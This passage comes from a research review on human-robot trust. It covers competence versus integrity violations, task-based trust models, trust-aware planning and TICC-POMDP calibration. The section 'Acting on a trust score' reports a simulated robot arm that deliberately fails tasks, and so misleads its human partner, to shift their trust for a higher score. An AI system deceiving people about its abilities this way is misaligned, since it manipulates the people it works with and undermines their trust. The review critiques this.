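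Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, used the two kinds of failure to study how a robot might regain trust. After each failure the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. Selfishness did more harm than incompetence to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again, and compensation was the most effective response. Nagy's thesis reports an experiment of the same design with 217 valid participants. After incompetence, willingness to collaborate again averaged 5.05 out of 7 when the robot offered compensation and 4.00 when it stayed silent. After selfishness, the averages were 2.84 and 2.62. Apologies led to lower ratings of honesty than silence did, perhaps because the robot apologised and then repeated the failure in the next round.

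In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found a similar division. Breaches of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected trust in performance.

People also seem to judge ability, integrity and benevolence separately in software that has no body and has done nothing wrong. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale for its output. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its ability at 5.40, its integrity at 4.81 and its benevolence at 4.14. Those who thought it more intelligent rated it higher on all three. After controlling for perceived intelligence, those who thought it more like a person rated it higher only on benevolence.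 These are correlations between answers in one survey. Neither the number of functions nor the rationale reliably affected any of the three ratings, and participants did not have to delegate anything.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the drone game in its idea of intention. In it, 44 students followed a virtual guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through two simulated military missions. In each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the device, or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because the team was losing time. Like the drones, a guide that gave the second explanation had taken a risk without ill will.

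Before the explanation, the explosion had lowered all three ratings of the guide, and ability fell about twice as much as benevolence or integrity. The drops were similar in both missions. The sensor explanation raised all three ratings again, and benevolence returned from 3.1 to its original 3.8 on a five-point scale. After the explanation about the route, ability partly recovered, from 2.4 to 2.8, integrity barely moved, and benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Participants evidently saw the guide's gamble with their safety as a sign of how much it cared about them, which is a more personal judgement than the drone players had to make about lost points. The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because only the sensor explanation included an admission of failure. Despite the different ratings, participants were not significantly less willing to take the risk-taking guide on another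 mission.

A study by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, also casts doubt on the effect on behaviour. Its 44 participants lent real money to a human or robot partner, who invested it by collecting boxes in a maze. In two of the five rounds, the partner either played badly, returned less than promised for no visible reason, or collected boxes that paid only itself. The amount returned was the same in all three cases. Bad play lowered ratings of ability the most, but otherwise the reason for the loss made no significant difference to the ratings or to how much people lent. A final report from the Air Force Research Laboratory, where Alarcon works (AFRL, 2021), even describes failures of ability as having much stronger effects than breaches of benevolence or integrity. However, the lending experiment had only about seven people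 for each combination of violation and partner, so it could easily have missed a difference as large as the one in Nagy's final round.

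## Building robots that model and calibrate trust

Xie and colleagues concluded from the drone game that a robot that tracks only a person's overall trust will predict that person's behavior poorly across several kinds of task. They also concluded that a robot meant to help people delegate well should correct their beliefs about its capability and intention, as well as their general level of trust. They suggest that this could encourage people to adopt machines such as smart wheelchairs and use them properly. The game didn't test either conclusion directly, because the drones never adapted to anyone, but Soh's group has built other systems that model trust. Soh told NUS Computing in 2020 that the aim was "mutual trust calibration", in which people learn when to trust robots and robots learn when to trust people.

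### Trust as a function of the task

Earlier computer models gave each person a single trust score, which rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Soh and colleagues replaced the score with a function, τ(x). It takes a description x of a task and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how much the person trusts the robot to do it. When the person watches the robot do one task, the whole function changes, most of all for similar tasks.

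The model works out similarity from the words in the task descriptions. A standard dictionary gives each word 50 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers, and the model averages these over the description. It then learns from people's trust ratings how to compress the 50 numbers into three, which makes each task a point in a small space. The similarity of two tasks is

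k = e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between their points. Tasks 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, so a success at one counts heavily towards trust in the other. At a distance of 2 the similarity is only 0.02, and a success hardly counts at all.

The best version updates trust with Bayes' rule and adds a small neural network that learns how people depart from the rule. This version also starts with a few imaginary successes and failures, fitted to the average participant, to represent what people expect of a robot before they see it do anything.

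Soh's team trained the models on ratings from their 32-person study of household and driving tasks. They left out about three people at a time and predicted those people's ratings. The table shows the average errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Single trust score | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| Function with task similarity only | 0.175 | 0.208 |
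| Function with starting expectations | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| Function with starting expectations and neural network | 0.158 | 0.172 |

On the original seven-point scale, the best model's predictions for household tasks were off by about 0.95 points, compared with about 1.09 for the single-score model. Most of this improvement came from the best model's starting expectations about which tasks people thought a robot could manage. Similarity between tasks did little on its own to improve predictions. The best model's advantage was larger when the researchers tested the models on a task they had left out, instead of on people they had left out. On the rescaled ratings, its errors were then 0.156 for household tasks and 0.163 for driving, compared with 0.195 and 0.222 for the single-score model.

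Word-based similarity can also produce badly wrong predictions. After a robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted sensible trust values of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana, but it also predicted 0.83 for navigating to the moon.

Like the study it is based on, the model covers only trust in a robot's capability, such as its ability to grip an object. It can't predict whether a person will doubt the robot's intentions.

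### Acting on a trust score

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis, Soh, Hsu and colleagues (2020) used a simpler model of trust to control what a robot does. Their robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves. The team scores 1 point when the arm clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing when the person takes the object. The team loses 4 points if the arm drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass, but there is no penalty for dropping a bottle.

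The arm's software models the job as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way of planning when an important fact is hidden. Here that fact is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The software gives each level a probability and revises these probabilities according to whether the person steps in and how well the arm performs. It then picks the action with the highest expected score over the whole task, so an action can be worthwhile because it reveals or changes the person's trust, even if it adds little to the score directly.

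In the experiments with people, the arm always succeeded, so the only problem was people trusting it too little. The trust-aware arm moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison arm that ignored trust started with the glass. People stepped in to save the glass 31% less often with the trust-aware arm in an online experiment with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20. Teams with the trust-aware arm also scored significantly higher in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004).

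The evidence that the trust score itself helped to predict people's behaviour is weaker. Adding trust to the model of when people intervene improved its log-likelihood only from −156.4 to −153.4 and required three extra terms, so the two models would have about the same AIC.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a case of too much trust, in which the arm breaks the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. The simulated arm first reaches for the can to test the person's trust. If the person doesn't step in, the software estimates that trust is high, and the arm deliberately fails to pick up the bottles so that the person will step in at the glass. This strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

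The result depends partly on how many points a failure loses. The researchers had cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, so deliberately failing at all three loses only 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

Soh warned in the NUS Computing interview that "intentional failures can have costs and be viewed as deceptive". The model cannot represent this risk, because it assumes that people never suspect the robot of deceiving them and judge it mainly by its ability. Someone who realised that the arm had failed on purpose might trust it less without doubting its ability.

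### Tracking what a person believes about the robot

After the drone study, Soh's group designed a system that tries to make people's beliefs about a robot more accurate. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had a person and a robot collect the items on a shopping list together. Only the person knew the list, and they couldn't tell the robot what was on it. Each partner couldn't pick up certain items, and neither knew the other's limits at the start.

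The system, called TICC-POMDP (short for Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP), keeps estimates of three hidden facts:

- the person's goal, which is the shopping list
- the person's abilities
- the person's beliefs about the robot's abilities.

The person's abilities matter partly because they affect what the robot can infer from the person's choices. If the person never picks up the cleaning fluid, software that assumes the person is fully capable will conclude that it isn't on the list, when the person may be unable to pick it up.

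A turn goes as follows.

1. The software simulates many ways the round could continue, using different guesses about the hidden facts, and chooses the robot's move with the best average reward.
2. The robot makes its move and succeeds or fails. The person sees the outcome, so the software updates its estimate of what the person believes about the robot.
3. The person makes a move, and the software updates its estimates of the person's goal and abilities.
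4. The robot earns a calibration reward for how closely the person's estimated beliefs match its true abilities, on top of the reward for collecting the right items.

The software represents beliefs about ability with two counts for each kind of item, one for successes (s) and one for failures (f). The expected chance of success is

p = s / (s + f)

and every new outcome adds 1 to one of the counts. If q is the robot's true chance of success, the calibration reward depends on the overlap

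min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q)

which is 1 when the belief is exactly right. Take an item that the robot can never lift, so that q = 0, and a person whose belief starts with counts of (1, 1).

| Failures seen | Counts | Expected success | Overlap with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 25% | 0.75 |
| 8 | (1, 9) | 10% | 0.90 |

The first failure changes a person's belief about the robot's capability the most. The robot receives the calibration reward at every step, so correcting that belief early also earns more than correcting it late. The starting counts here are only an illustration, because Lee and colleagues' software started from the assumption that people thought the robot was perfectly capable. Such a belief can take longer to correct. With starting counts of (9, 1), for example, it would take eight failures to reach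 50%.

The robot can also communicate a limit without a real accident, for instance by hovering over an item that it can't pick up. The simulated arm, by contrast, deliberately failed with bottles that it could lift. The table-clearing software would mislead people whenever that improved the team's score. TICC-POMDP discourages such deception by reducing the calibration reward when the robot pretends that it can't lift something, although a large enough task reward could still outweigh that reduction.

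The system assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs only about half as much as the rule implies. At that rate, a person who started at 50% would still expect success 36% of the time after two failures, while the system would estimate their belief at 25%. The system might then stop teaching too early.

### The shopping experiment

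Lee and colleagues tested the system with 28 people and a real robot. Half of the participants worked with TICC-POMDP, and half with a standard planner that inferred the shopping list but did not model abilities or receive a calibration reward. Participants could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Both could pick up green cups. Half of the yellow cups had faults that showed only under ultraviolet light, and the robot chose a good one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the person. Each pair played five rounds. In each round, the partners had six moves each to collect eight or nine items, which left only three or four moves for mistakes and teaching.

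The researchers excluded four participants for failing a consistency check. After the last round, these participants had said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning fluid, which they couldn't pick up at all. Their answers may have been careless, but they also expressed a wrong belief about the robot's relative ability, which the system was supposed to correct. Excluding people for something the system could affect might bias the comparison, especially in such a small sample.

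Among the remaining 24, teams with TICC-POMDP earned significantly more task reward over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). Participants' beliefs about the robot's abilities also became more accurate over the rounds. The experiment can't show how much the calibration reward contributed, because the standard planner also lacked the model of the person's abilities. The better scores might have come mostly from guessing the shopping list more accurately.

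After the final round, people whose robot used TICC-POMDP agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot to collaborate with them (p = 0.037). There was no significant difference in whether they thought the robot trusted them, understood their abilities or could infer their intentions. One result in four below 0.05 is weak evidence. The trust result would not pass the threshold of 0.0125 that Lee and colleagues used to allow for four tests when they compared task rewards.

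Higher trust is also an odd goal for a calibration system. If people start out thinking a robot can pick up everything, accurate information should make them trust it less with the sweets.

The larger gap is that TICC-POMDP does not estimate what the person thinks the robot is trying to do. The "intent" it calibrates is the person's own. It assumes that the robot and the person have the same goal, which is reasonable for a shared shopping list. But this leaves out the belief about the robot's intention that made cautious and risk-seeking players react so differently to the same drone.

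Adding that belief would take more than another set of counts. People can see whether a robot picked up a cup, but they have to infer its aims from its choices, which also depend on its abilities. A drone that always flies to clear sites may be cautious or unable to handle rain. TICC-POMDP already makes this kind of inference about the person, so a natural extension would be to model the person as making the same kind of inference about the robot.

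### Adopting the person's values

Changing the robot's aims is another way to deal with a mismatch. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 54 students in total. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy, but meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points.

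The robot's values were represented by a weight w on health and a weight 1 − w on time. Each participant did three missions, each with a different version of the robot. The first version assumed that the participant shared its values. The second learned the participant's values from their choices but kept giving advice based on its own. The third, the adaptive version, learned the participant's values and adopted them.

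In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robot started with a good estimate of the participants' values, based on earlier data from similar people. In the second, with 24 people, it started with no information about them.

| Average result | Assumed shared values | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust, no starting estimate | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
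| Advice followed out of 40, good starting estimate | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Advice followed out of 40, no starting estimate | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

In the second experiment, people trusted the robot more when it adopted their values (p ≤ 0.003 against each of the other versions). In the first, adopting their values made no difference to trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on the one that assumed shared values (average ratings of 3.70 and 4.34 out of 7). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's changes made it less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

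Shared values may still matter despite the result of the first experiment, because all three robots probably had values close to the participants' from the start, and all three earned high trust. Together, the experiments suggest that matching values matter and that learning helps when the values don't already match. This fits the intention alignment in the drone data.

The size of the effect also depends on how bad the mismatch was. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same four researchers simulated this kind of mission with equal penalties for an injury and a delay. A robot that gives health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w would recommend the vehicle when w × p is greater than 1 − w, where p is the chance that a gunman is present. A robot with w = 0.7 would recommend it whenever p is above 43%, but one that weighs health and time equally would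 never do so, however dangerous the site. The researchers don't report the fixed values of the robots in their second experiment with people. If those robots gave similarly reckless advice, the adaptive version was compared with a weak alternative.

In the simulations, mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust also stayed low when both partners were extremely cautious, even though their values matched. The simulated people judged advice by its outcome, so using the vehicle seemed like a waste of time whenever a site turned out to be empty. Bhat and colleagues concluded that it may not always be best for a robot to adopt a person's values completely.

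### Correcting beliefs about a robot's aims

Changing a robot's aims is different from correcting people's beliefs about those aims. A cautious player might hesitate to delegate because the drone seems to be a risk-taker. If the drone is actually cautious, accurate information alone could make the player more willing to delegate. If it is a risk-taker, accurate information should leave the player's doubts in place, and only a change in the drone's aims would give the player a good reason to delegate more.

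In their two experiments, Bhat and colleagues tested only a change in the robot's aims. They did not tell participants which version of the robot they had, or ask them what they thought it valued. Trust may have risen because people recognised that the robot shared their priorities, or just because they liked its advice.

Some researchers have worked on beliefs about a robot's aims. The drone paper cites work by Huang and colleagues on how robots can communicate their objectives. Bhat and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a person supervised a group of robots that were learning the person's values from corrections. The person had to work out what the robots had learned so far, and the researchers measured how accurate these estimates were. This comes close to calibrating beliefs about intention, but the robots were trying to copy the person's values, whereas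 a robot like the risk-seeking drone has a fixed aim of its own.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have built a robot that corrects people's beliefs about both its capability and its intention. Recent work tends to define calibration in terms of capability. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) uses a definition of trust that includes a person's goals, but describes calibration as matching trust to a system's actual abilities. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends supervised first sessions and standard signals, similar to traffic signals, to show what a robot can and can't do. It says users should know a robot's abilities, likely failures and proper role, which comes closer to intention but leaves out how the robot weighs one goal against another. Soh's lab, the CLeAR group, has since worked on assistive communication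 and on using large language models to predict human behaviour, but its publication list has no title about calibrating people's beliefs about a robot's intentions.
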